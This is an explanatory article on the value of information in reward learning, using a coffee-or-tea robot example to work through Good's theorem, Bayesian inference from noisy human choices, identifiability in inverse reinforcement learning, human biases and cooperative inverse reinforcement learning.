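# The value of information in reward learning: when human behaviour tells a machine what people want, and when its reason to learn runs out

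## What is information about a person's preferences worth to a machine that acts for her?

Reward learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can learn what a person wants from what she does, including her choices, answers and corrections. It exists because people usually cannot write down in advance everything they care about, so a machine given a written goal may well pursue the wrong one. The value of information, an older idea from decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by finding something out before choosing. Combining the two lets us ask precisely when a machine that works for someone has a reason to watch her, ask her or wait for her verdict, and when it no longer does.

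A small example illustrates most of the argument. A robot (here the term includes software assistants) is about to bring its user a drink. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants coffee and a 30% chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot can pour now or try to learn more first.

### A robot with someone else's goal

The robot does not know the reward parameter, θ, which fixes how much the human values each outcome. In the example, θ is either "coffee" or "tea". In a more serious application, it might be a long list of weights. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model assistants, for which θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary words.

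The robot's belief is a probability distribution over θ. When the human does something, the robot revises that belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that she would act this way if θ were true

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The last factor is a model of the human. To supply it, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for instance, use a language model to simulate how a user with a given intent would reply.

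In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a reward function, but only the human knows its parameter θ. θ is drawn at random, the robot starts with only a prior belief about it, and both act to maximize the shared reward. Berkeley researchers introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' conversational version, the shared reward is the value of the final result to the user, minus the burden on her of reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions.

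The robot in such a game gets reward for the drink, not for knowing θ. Knowing θ helps it only so far as this leads to a better drink, so the value of information is the right measure of what the robot can gain from observing the human's behaviour.

An assistance game has two decision-makers. But if we fix a rule for how the human acts given θ, the robot faces a one-player problem (a partially observable Markov decision process) in which some facts are hidden and the human's actions are clues to them. The theory of the value of information applies to one-player problems like this.

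### Why looking first cannot hurt, on average

Write R(a, θ) for the reward of action a when the truth is θ, and z for the result of some observation. The value of the observation is

E_z [ max_a E( R(a, θ) | z ) ] − max_a E( R(a, θ) )

The term after the minus sign is the most the robot can expect to achieve by acting on its present belief. The term before it is what the robot can expect on average if it sees a result before choosing its best action, with each possible result weighted by how likely the robot now thinks it is. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, named this difference the expected value of sample information. They also defined its upper limit, the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of an experiment that reveals θ exactly. For the drinks, this limit is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

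(A warning about words: Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the reward of acting now. They make the comparison with acting as a separate step.)

The value of an observation can be zero but never negative, provided that making it doesn't itself reduce the reward and the robot can ignore it. Let a* be the best action on the robot's present belief. After any result z, a* is still available, so the best action then has an expected reward at least as high as that of a*. Averaged over all the possible results, the expected reward of a* equals its expected reward today, because the robot's possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its present belief. So observing before choosing does at least as well as choosing now. The two are equal only when a* would still be among the best actions after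 every result that could occur.

I. J. Good published the best-known version of this theorem in a three-page note in 1967. As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the proof depends on the order of two operations. The informed chooser takes a maximum for each result and then sums, while the uninformed chooser sums over results and then takes one maximum. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

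Good was answering a philosophical puzzle unrelated to machines. In 1957 A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose someone is betting on a horse. The theory Ayer was attacking gives one probability that the horse wins given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else known about the race as well. Both are correct, so why is the second a better guide to the bet? Good answered that acting on the second has an expected payoff at least as high as acting on the first.

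Several people had the idea before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it through an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper on repeated bets by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Skyrms came across Ramsey's note in the Ramsey archive in 1986. Good acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer.

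Ayer's puzzle was about using evidence one already has, while the theorem is about gathering more. In Torsell's account, Good replied that consulting one's own records also counts as an observation. So when a robot has a log of last month's drinks orders, the theorem applies to reading it, provided that doing so takes practically no effort.

### The drinks, worked through

Suppose the human is in the next room with the door shut, and she calls out what she wants. The robot hears the right word with probability q and the wrong one otherwise.

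If q = 0.9, the robot hears "coffee" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and its belief in coffee rises to about 0.95. It hears "tea" with probability 0.34, in which case its belief in coffee drops to about 0.21 and it switches to tea. Its expected reward is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for pouring coffee at once, so the word through the door is worth 0.2.

Now suppose the door is thicker, with q = 0.65. The probability the robot assigns to coffee rises to 0.81 if it hears "coffee" and falls to 0.56 if it hears "tea". Coffee is still the better bet in both cases, so the robot pours coffee whatever it hears, and listening is worth nothing even though it changes the robot's belief.

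If a robot assigns probability p to the drink the person more likely wants, and can observe a signal of accuracy q (both at least one half), the signal's value is max(q, p) − p. A single signal is therefore useful only if its accuracy exceeds the robot's existing confidence. For example, the 90% signal has no value to a robot that is already 95% sure the person wants coffee.

| Accuracy of the signal | Belief in coffee after hearing "coffee" | Belief in coffee after hearing "tea" | Expected information gain (bits) | Value |
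|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.3 |

All of the 0.2 in the 90% case comes from the times the robot hears "tea". Raiffa and Schlaifer give each possible result a value, which is the gain, judged after the result is known, over the action one would have taken without it. Hearing "coffee" has a value of zero, since the robot would have poured coffee anyway. Hearing "tea" has a value of about 0.59, because tea now has an expected reward of 0.79 and coffee 0.21. The robot hears "tea" with probability 0.34, and 0.34 × 0.59 gives the 0.2.

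The theorem is about the average, so listening can still get the human the wrong drink in a particular case. In 7% of cases, she wants coffee but gets tea because the robot listened and misheard her. In 27% of cases, she wants tea and gets it because the robot listened. Listening is worth 0.2, the difference between the two.

A graph helps to explain why the value stays at zero and then starts to climb. The expected reward of the robot's best action, plotted against the robot's belief in coffee, forms a V. It falls in a straight line from 1 at certainty of tea to 0.5 at even odds, then rises in a straight line back to 1 at certainty of coffee. An observation splits the robot's belief into two or more possible later beliefs, and its value is the average height of the graph at those later beliefs minus the height at the present one. The 65% signal splits 0.7 into 0.81 and 0.56, which lie on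 the same arm of the V, so averaging gains nothing. The 90% signal splits it into 0.95 and 0.21, which lie on opposite sides of the kink, so the average is higher than the graph at 0.7. Skyrms draws the general version with three actions, one of which is the best choice under uncertainty but would be wrong for someone who knew the truth.

An in-between action like that makes information much less valuable. Suppose the robot can bring a tray with both drinks, which is worth 0.9 whichever she wants because one drink is wasted. The robot is as uncertain about her taste as before, but perfect information is now worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the 90% signal about 0.04 instead of 0.2.

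The flat stretch, where evidence changes the robot's belief but has no value, depends on the robot having only a few actions to choose from. In Ramsey's note, as Skyrms reports it, the action can be varied continuously, and each degree of belief has a different best setting. The graph then curves everywhere, so any evidence that bears on the question has positive value. Suppose the robot sets a dial for the strength of the coffee from 0 to 1, the human wants 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the robot loses the square of its error. The 65% signal, which was useless for choosing between two cups, is now worth about 0.016. This value is small, but it is positive because the robot can turn the dial slightly when its belief changes slightly.

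### Information, and information worth having

The example distinguishes three easily confused quantities. Uncertainty is how spread out the robot's belief is. Expected information gain is how much an observation is expected to change that belief. The table gives it as the expected fall in uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The value of information is the expected improvement in reward. An observation has value only if some possible result would change what the robot does.

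The amount of information a question yields and the value of that information to the robot can differ widely. Suppose the robot also has no idea whether its user prefers the blue mug or the red one, and only the blue mug is clean. Asking about mugs would settle a full bit of uncertainty about θ, while asking about coffee and tea would settle 0.88 bits. A robot that picked its questions by information gain would ask about the mug, then pour coffee into the blue one, as it would have done without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise assistants that choose questions by expected information gain because the measure ignores the reward at stake, so a question can score highly even if its answer has no bearing on anything the assistant has to do. For the same reason, if the right drink were worth 100 instead of 1, every value in the table would be a hundred times larger, but the column of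 bits would not change.

Information gain can still be a useful goal, because both mugs may be clean tomorrow. A robot that will serve the same person for years should consider later decisions as well as the present one, and the more decisions there are, the more likely any given fact about her is to change one of them.

Observations can also be valuable together even when each is worth nothing alone. One word heard through the thick door is worth zero to the robot. But two words heard with independent errors are worth about 0.04, because tea becomes the better choice if both sound like "tea". So a robot that values observations one at a time, and stops when the next is worth nothing, can stop too early.

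### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's theorem is often quoted without its conditions, but Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, says that without them the conclusion is plainly false. The conditions should be stated carefully, because an assistant at work may well violate any of them.

The observation has to be free. If it has a cost, the robot must subtract that cost from the observation's expected value, and the result, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the "expected net gain of sampling", can be negative.

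The robot has to be able to ignore what it finds. This requires that every action open to it before observing is still open afterwards, on the same terms, and that observing does not disturb the thing observed. Skyrms illustrates the point with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry.

The proof calculates averages using the robot's own beliefs, and it assumes the robot is certain that it will revise those beliefs correctly and act on them sensibly. Skyrms states the result as a claim about belief, writing that "coherence requires you to believe in the value of knowledge". A robot that believes the door lets nine words in ten through will value listening at 0.2, but whether its user gets better drinks depends on how many words the door actually lets through. To conclude that information has non-negative value for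 the human herself, we must also assume that the robot has modelled her and her surroundings correctly.

The theorem also assumes Savage's decision theory, which treats the state of the world as separate from the agent's action. Skyrms notes that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, where an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the state.

Finally, there must be a single decision-maker, who observes, chooses and is the only one to adjust to the new information. An assistance game meets this condition only while the human's way of acting stays fixed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a close analogue of the theorem to argue that a robot unsure of its user's preferences has reason to leave her able to switch it off. The robot's "observation" in that game is a decision made by another agent, the user.

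## When does a human's action reveal anything about what she wants?

A person's decision can tell the robot something only if she would be likelier to make it under some values of θ than under others. If its likelihood is the same for every θ, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief where it began. In symbols, an action x carries information about her preferences exactly when

P(x | θ₁) ≠ P(x | θ₂)

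for some pair of values that the robot thinks possible. In the drinks example there is only one pair, and the likelihood ratio, P(x | coffee) / P(x | tea), measures how strong the evidence is. The robot's odds on coffee start at 7 to 3, and each independent action multiplies them by its ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves them alone.

Much human behaviour has a ratio of 1. If she fetches a cup, the robot learns nothing about whether she prefers coffee or tea, because she needs a cup for both. If she leans on a panel with two buttons and hits one at random, the press looks like an order but is equally likely under either preference. If the cupboard holds only tea, she would make tea even if she preferred coffee. If the office vending machine is faulty and dispenses coffee half the time and tea the other half, a press is worth 0.5 to her whichever she prefers, so a robot that starts out 70% sure she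 prefers coffee would still be 70% sure after watching her use the machine for a year.

What the robot learns from her action also depends on what it already believes. If the robot also thought that she might want no drink, the cup would be good evidence against that. A robot that is already certain of θ has no other value to compare it with, so it can learn nothing more about θ from what she does.

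### Choices with mistakes in them

Someone who wants coffee usually reaches for the coffee, but now and then she is distracted and picks up the tea. Much of the work on reward learning therefore treats the human as noisily rational. She chooses option c from a set C with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(R(c, θ)/β) / Σ exp(R(c′, θ)/β)

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β is the noise level. As β approaches 0 she always takes the best option, and as β grows her choices approach coin tosses. (Many papers write β for the inverse quantity, a "rationality" coefficient that rises as mistakes become rarer.)

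If two drinks are worth 1 and 0 to her, the formula says she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)). At β = 0.5 that probability is 0.88 and the likelihood ratio is 7.4. If the robot sees her reach for tea, its belief that she prefers coffee falls from 0.7 to 0.24, so it makes tea. At β = 2 the probability is 0.62 and the ratio is only 1.65. Seeing her reach for tea then lowers the belief to 0.59, so the robot still makes coffee. Her choice is informative at both noise levels, but watching it is worth 0.18 at β = 0.5 and nothing at β = 2. The value reaches zero at about β = 1.18, where she picks the better drink 70% of the time, as often as the robot would by guessing coffee.

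Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the softmax formula above from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of finding the best. If we know only that her choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, the formula gives the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the one that assumes nothing further about her. In the drinks example, an average shortfall of 0.12 corresponds to β = 0.5. The derivation makes the formula a sensible default for a modeller who knows nothing more about her. It doesn't show that people's mistakes follow the formula, and systematic biases are mistakes of a different kind.

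The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to noise. If we multiply both the rewards and β by four, the probability of every choice stays the same, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careless person with a strong preference from a careful person with a weak one. To address this, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, first ask a person to pursue a reward the robot already knows, then fit β to how well she does. In their experiments, four known rewards with five pieces of feedback on each were enough to get a usable β.

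### Reading feedback as a choice from a set

The formula needs a set of options, but in much of daily life nobody has listed one. Jeon and colleagues propose working it out by asking, for any piece of human behaviour, what else the person could have done and what each alternative would have meant for the robot's course of action.

| What the human does | What she could have done instead | What her choice compares |
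|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours shown to her | Pick the other | The two behaviours |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it any other way | The robot's movement after each possible push |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping here and finishing the plan |
| Does nothing | Switch it off | Finishing the plan and stopping here |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Leave it in another state | The past actions that would lead to each state |

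In the off-switch example, the robot has started making coffee, she is watching with her hand near the switch, and β = 0.5. Getting no drink is worth 0 to her, the same as getting the wrong one. If she wants coffee, she switches the robot off with probability 0.12, by mistake. If she wants tea, stopping and continuing are equally bad, so she switches it off with probability 0.5. A shutdown therefore favours tea by a ratio of 4.2, and the robot's belief in coffee falls from 0.7 to 0.36. If she does nothing, the ratio is 1.8 in favour of coffee and the belief rises to 0.80. Her silence is weaker evidence than a shutdown, and it is evidence only if she could have intervened. If she was out of the room, silence was her only option, so the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 0.7.

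A tidy room is a record of many such choices. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of an unbroken vase in Alice's house. Alice has had plenty of time to break it if she wanted to, so a robot that has never met her can infer that it should leave the vase intact. The robot can also infer goals to pursue, since a full basket of apples by the tree must have been filled by someone, which suggests that Alice wants apples picked. These inferences depend on Alice having been there, because an intact vase in a house that nobody has entered is not evidence of what anyone wants.

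A human's choice can't reveal how much she cares about something that is the same in every option. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. The human compares two routes to the same destination, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. The robot can rule out every reward function under which crossing the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the destination, since both routes end there. If she demonstrates a route instead, the alternatives include routes that end elsewhere, so her demonstration is also evidence about the destination.

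A demonstration does not always give the robot more information than an answer to a two-way question, even though it picks one route out of all possible routes. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations yielded more information early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons yielded more later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when the human acts very noisily, even with the same β for both.

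The kind of feedback she chooses to give can also show what she wants. In another of Jeon and colleagues' simulations, the human could either correct a robot's path near a patch of lava or switch the robot off. When every possible correction still led through lava, she tended to switch it off, and a robot that considered the corrections she had passed over became more confident that lava was bad. When she corrected the path instead of switching the robot off, it learned that reaching the goal mattered to her. A robot that ignored the kind of feedback she hadn't used made neither inference and later performed worse.

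The robot's inference depends on guessing her options correctly. Suppose she wants coffee but the jar is empty, so she makes tea. The correct ratio is 1, because she could not have made coffee. A robot that believes the jar is full instead applies the ratio of 7.4, lowers its probability that she wants coffee to 0.24, and brings her tea from then on. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the plain packet, which is cheaper and holds more, concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

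The error can even lead the robot to infer the reverse of her preferences. In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the human had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared her route with a set of shorter, safer ones that she did not have. Hers was the worst in that set, so the robot inferred that she wanted long walks through lava. Across random cases of this type, where the human's and robot's sets each held options missing from the other and the best option was only in the robot's set, the average loss was 2.06 units of reward. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of her options and some others. But the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, because most of the false beliefs did not change what the robot did.

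### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Suppose now that the robot correctly identifies the human's options and can watch her long enough to learn her policy, the rule by which she acts in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working back from that policy to her reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central obstacle, which they call degeneracy. The same policy is optimal for many reward functions.

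They characterised that set exactly. Let R be a list of the rewards for being in each state, P_π the table of probabilities for moving between states when she follows her policy, P_a the same table if she always took action a, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Her policy is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to her, so the condition is that the action she takes leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Many reward functions satisfy it, including R = 0, since no action is a mistake for a person who cares about nothing.

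A person's choices can show which drink she prefers without showing by how much. Suppose she never errs and takes coffee whenever both coffee and tea are available. If coffee is worth 1 to her and no drink is worth 0, tea could be worth 0.1 or 0.9, and a robot can't tell which, however many of these choices it watches. The difference matters if the coffee machine starts working only half the time. Trying for coffee is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should do that if tea is worth 0.1, but bring tea if it is worth 0.9.

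A robot can learn more from her choices if she sometimes makes mistakes, because their frequency reveals how strongly she prefers one drink as well as which one she prefers. If she is noisily rational with a known β of 0.5 and takes coffee 88% of the time, the two drinks must differ in value by 1. If she takes coffee 60% of the time, they differ by only 0.2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, comparisons with softmax noise narrow down the reward function further than comparisons without error. They stress that this requires unlimited data and noise of exactly that form. One error-free answer is still more useful to a robot that only has to choose a drink today.

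Noise doesn't remove every ambiguity once actions have later consequences. Every morning she leaves the hall by the left-hand door, and the kitchen is behind it. Does she want the kitchen, or does she simply like that door? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much room there is for such alternatives. For a noisily rational person who looks ahead, the reward functions that fit her policy π are all those of the form

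R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, and v any function of the state whatever. Her behaviour fixes the first term. The function v stands for how much she values being in each state from then on, and the robot can fill it in as it pleases. Counting gives the same answer. With two rooms and three actions in each there are six rewards to find, but the three probabilities in each room must add up to 1, so her policy supplies only four independent numbers. One unknown per room is left over. Her behaviour reveals the immediate reward of an action together with the value of where it leads, but not how the total divides between them.

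Chance can also hide a preference. The faulty vending machine is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. If we move reward from one random outcome of an action to another but keep the average the same, her behaviour doesn't change.

### Which ambiguities matter

Some of these gaps are harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which policies are optimal in any surroundings. Whether four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 is a matter of units, like dollars and cents. (Units do start to matter when the robot must weigh her reward against something measured separately, such as another person's.)

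Skalse and colleagues give a more general test. Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a task if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to that task. If the task is to choose an action, the robot doesn't need to distinguish between values of θ that favour the same action. According to them, most kinds of data pass this test when the task is to find an optimal policy in the environment where the robot learned. Error-free comparisons are one exception, for the reason the unreliable coffee machine illustrates.

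Requiring the surroundings to stay the same is demanding, though. Suppose a technician repairs the vending machine so that it always gives tea. A press is now worth 1 to a tea drinker and nothing to a coffee drinker, but a year of watching her use the old machine would not show which she is. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the outcome of an action, and the robot learned from data with the redistribution ambiguity, then its learned reward for an action could be anything wherever that action has different effects in the new surroundings. A robot that had no reason to learn more about her may therefore gain a strong one when her surroundings change.

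Changing the surroundings also resolves the ambiguity. We could put the kitchen behind the right-hand door and watch which way she goes. Amin and Singh give a grid-world example in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is too, and the agent chooses routes through y when they are no longer than the alternatives. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, so y must have some value, and the robot can start to compare the values of x and y.

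An experimenter who can build any environment needs surprisingly few of them to learn an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first make the agent choose between states, many pairs at once, and halve the list of candidates for the best and the worst each time. Then they offer the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until they have bracketed that state's value. The number of environments they need to find the rewards of d states with error ε, up to an arbitrary choice of units, grows only like log(d/ε).

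They concede that such control is unrealistic, and also test the case where the experimenter can only move walls in a ten-by-ten maze. The agent values one square at 10, five at 1 and the rest at 0. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings. Using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, worked well for finding the true one.

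Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough. If a noisily rational person acts on the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or with two different discount factors, her two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. This requires fewer environments than Amin and Singh's approach because how often she makes each choice indicates how strongly she prefers it. A deadline can also replace the second environment. The future counts for less near the end, so changes in her behaviour as the deadline approaches can separate immediate reward from later value, if she can reach enough different states and the robot knows what the final state is worth to her. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies several demonstrators who share one reward but have different dynamics or discount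 factors.

These results assume that the robot knows her policy exactly and knows how she turns her preferences into actions. A real robot has to estimate her policy from a limited number of choices, and Cao and colleagues point out that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimates can become large errors in the inferred reward.

### Preferences or planning errors?

Without that last assumption, changing the surroundings no longer helps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits it, given a suitable planner. The person might be a competent planner who wants what she gets, she might be indifferent to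 everything and act from habit, or she might want the exact opposite of what she gets and always fail to get it.

The noisily rational formula makes the last possibility precise. Suppose she takes coffee 88% of the time. That fits a preference for coffee with β = 0.5 and a preference for tea with β = −0.5 equally well, because a negative β describes someone who usually picks the worse option. Reversing both the reward and the sign of β leaves every probability unchanged in every environment, so watching her choose in different kitchens can't distinguish the two explanations.

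Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse explanation. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for the perverse explanation is the original program plus two minus signs, so it is barely longer. The explanation from pure habit is among the shortest, since it only describes her behaviour. They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each of her many biases acts on each kind of decision. This last argument is informal and more open to dispute, but the main result doesn't depend on it.

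They conclude that the robot needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wishes, and that this assumption must come from something other than watching people. They call such assumptions normative. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is making a mistake.

Under the likelihood condition, what her choice reveals depends on how likely the robot already thinks she is to pick what she likes. If the robot considers β = 0.5 and β = −0.5 equally likely, whichever drink she prefers, then the probability that she reaches for coffee is 0.5 whether she wants coffee or tea. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 for any sequence of choices between the two drinks. If the robot instead starts out 90% sure that she tends to pick what she likes, one reach for coffee has a ratio of 4.1. But if it watches indefinitely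 and she takes coffee 88% of the time, its belief that she prefers coffee rises from 70% and levels off at about 95%, because a tea drinker who tends to pick the drink she likes less would behave identically.

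## Do human mistakes and deliberate teaching make behaviour more or less informative?

Suppose a robot knows how a particular person turns her wishes into actions. If it interprets her actions correctly, it may learn more from her when she has certain kinds of weakness, or is trying to teach it, than it would from someone who never makes a mistake.

When a person makes a single choice between two drinks, random error only makes the choice weaker evidence of which one she prefers. A systematic bias pushes her behaviour in a particular direction, and that direction can depend on what she wants.

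Suppose she is on her way to lunch, which matters far more to her than any drink, and the canteen is about to close. A trolley by the door has coffee but no tea, and stopping there would make her miss lunch. If she is far-sighted, she walks past whether she prefers coffee or tea, so the robot learns nothing about which she prefers. If she thinks only one step ahead, she stops if she wants coffee but not if she wants tea. A robot that knows she is short-sighted can infer her preference from whether she stops. But if she stops and the robot thinks she is far-sighted, it will conclude that she would rather have coffee than lunch.

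### Biases that a robot can use

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such cases by altering the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values each situation:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The value of state s is the immediate reward r plus the value of the next state s′ discounted by γ, averaged over the possible outcomes of her best action a. Changing one part of this equation at a time gives a family of imperfect planners.

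| Part changed | The change | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| max | Give some weight to worse actions | Makes random errors |
| P | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between probabilities | Over- or underestimates her control over events |
| P | Shift probability towards good or bad outcomes | Optimist or pessimist |
| r | Compress large rewards and scale losses separately | Dislikes losses, neglects scale |
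| r + γV | Count the peak reward instead of the sum | Cares only about the most intense moment |
| γ | Discount the future more steeply, or stop planning after a few steps | Short-sighted |

Chan and colleagues simulated the people in this study, because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or look up her true reward function. They generated 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the robot an exact model of the bias. After 30 observed steps, every bias except the one affecting r had some setting at which the robot learned more than from a perfect planner. Optimism helped most, followed by underestimating one's control, then by a little random noise (β = 0.1). Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse. The comparison used each bias at its best setting, so it shows that a bias can help, but not how often a real person's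 biases would.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where the robot had to work out which of four reward functions a merging driver had and could gain at most 2 bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever her reward function, so the robot gained only 0.006 bits. It gained 0.81 bits from a driver who planned five steps ahead, and 1.0 bit from one who planned three steps ahead, because she would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. However, more information didn't always lead to more reward. When Chan and colleagues used a different inference method and had the robot act on the result, its normalised return was 0.98 with the five-step driver and 0.94 with the three-step one.

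They also prove that the difference can be as large as information theory allows. In some environments a perfect planner behaves identically under every reward function, while an imperfect one behaves differently under each. Given unlimited data, even ordinary noisy rationality can achieve this with one state and two actions, because how often a noisy person errs shows how strong her preference is.

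All of these gains depend on the robot having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat a biased person as just noisy, it often gave the true reward function less probability after watching her than before. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the difference between any two biases. But a rough model was often good enough. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its degree usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

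### Trusting her too much or too little

A robot can also do worse than its prior by getting only the noise level wrong. Suppose it assumes that β = 2 when the truth is β = 0.5, so that she reaches for the drink she wants only 62% of the time. When she reaches for tea, the robot trusts her and makes tea. It therefore gets her drink right 62% of the time, but it would have been right 70% of the time if it had ignored her and always made coffee.

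With the error reversed, the robot assumes β = 2 when the true value is 0.5. It ignores her and stays at 70%, when it could have reached 88%. Too little trust causes the larger loss here (0.18 against 0.08), but only too much trust leaves her worse off than if the robot had never observed her.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend that the robot err on the side of trusting the person too little. If she chose the best option, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of her choice, whatever noise level the robot assumes. If she slipped, the probability of her choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the robot assumes she is more reliable. But the first argument assumes a robot that starts with no leaning either way. The drinks robot leans towards coffee, so trusting her too little also has a drawback.

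They also argue against using one noise level for everything a person does, since she may be careless when demonstrating but careful when comparing options. In one simulation, the person was short-sighted and fixated on peak rewards. They scored the robot by regret, scaled so that perfect behaviour scores 0 and random behaviour scores 1. A robot using the default β = 1 had a regret of 0.37. Fitting β to her demonstrations cut this to 0.11. Using an exact model of her biases cut it to 0.05, but that further gain was well within the margin of error. Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic, because no level of random noise imitates optimism well.

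In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues used slippery controls to make demonstrations hard to give. Fitting the reliability parameter β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped especially when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a robot that misjudges a person's reliability also requests the wrong kind.

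### Why acting as if alone is a poor way to teach

So far, the human has done her own task while the robot watched. In an assistance game, she also benefits from what the robot learns, so she has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to get it. She would do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat too long.

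They prove the point with a game in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Let θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, and the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

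Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The theorem is that in some games, the human's best reply to a robot that expects solitary behaviour is to stop behaving that way. It doesn't guarantee a large gain. In this game, the gain averaged over all values of θ is only about 0.27 on top of 69.

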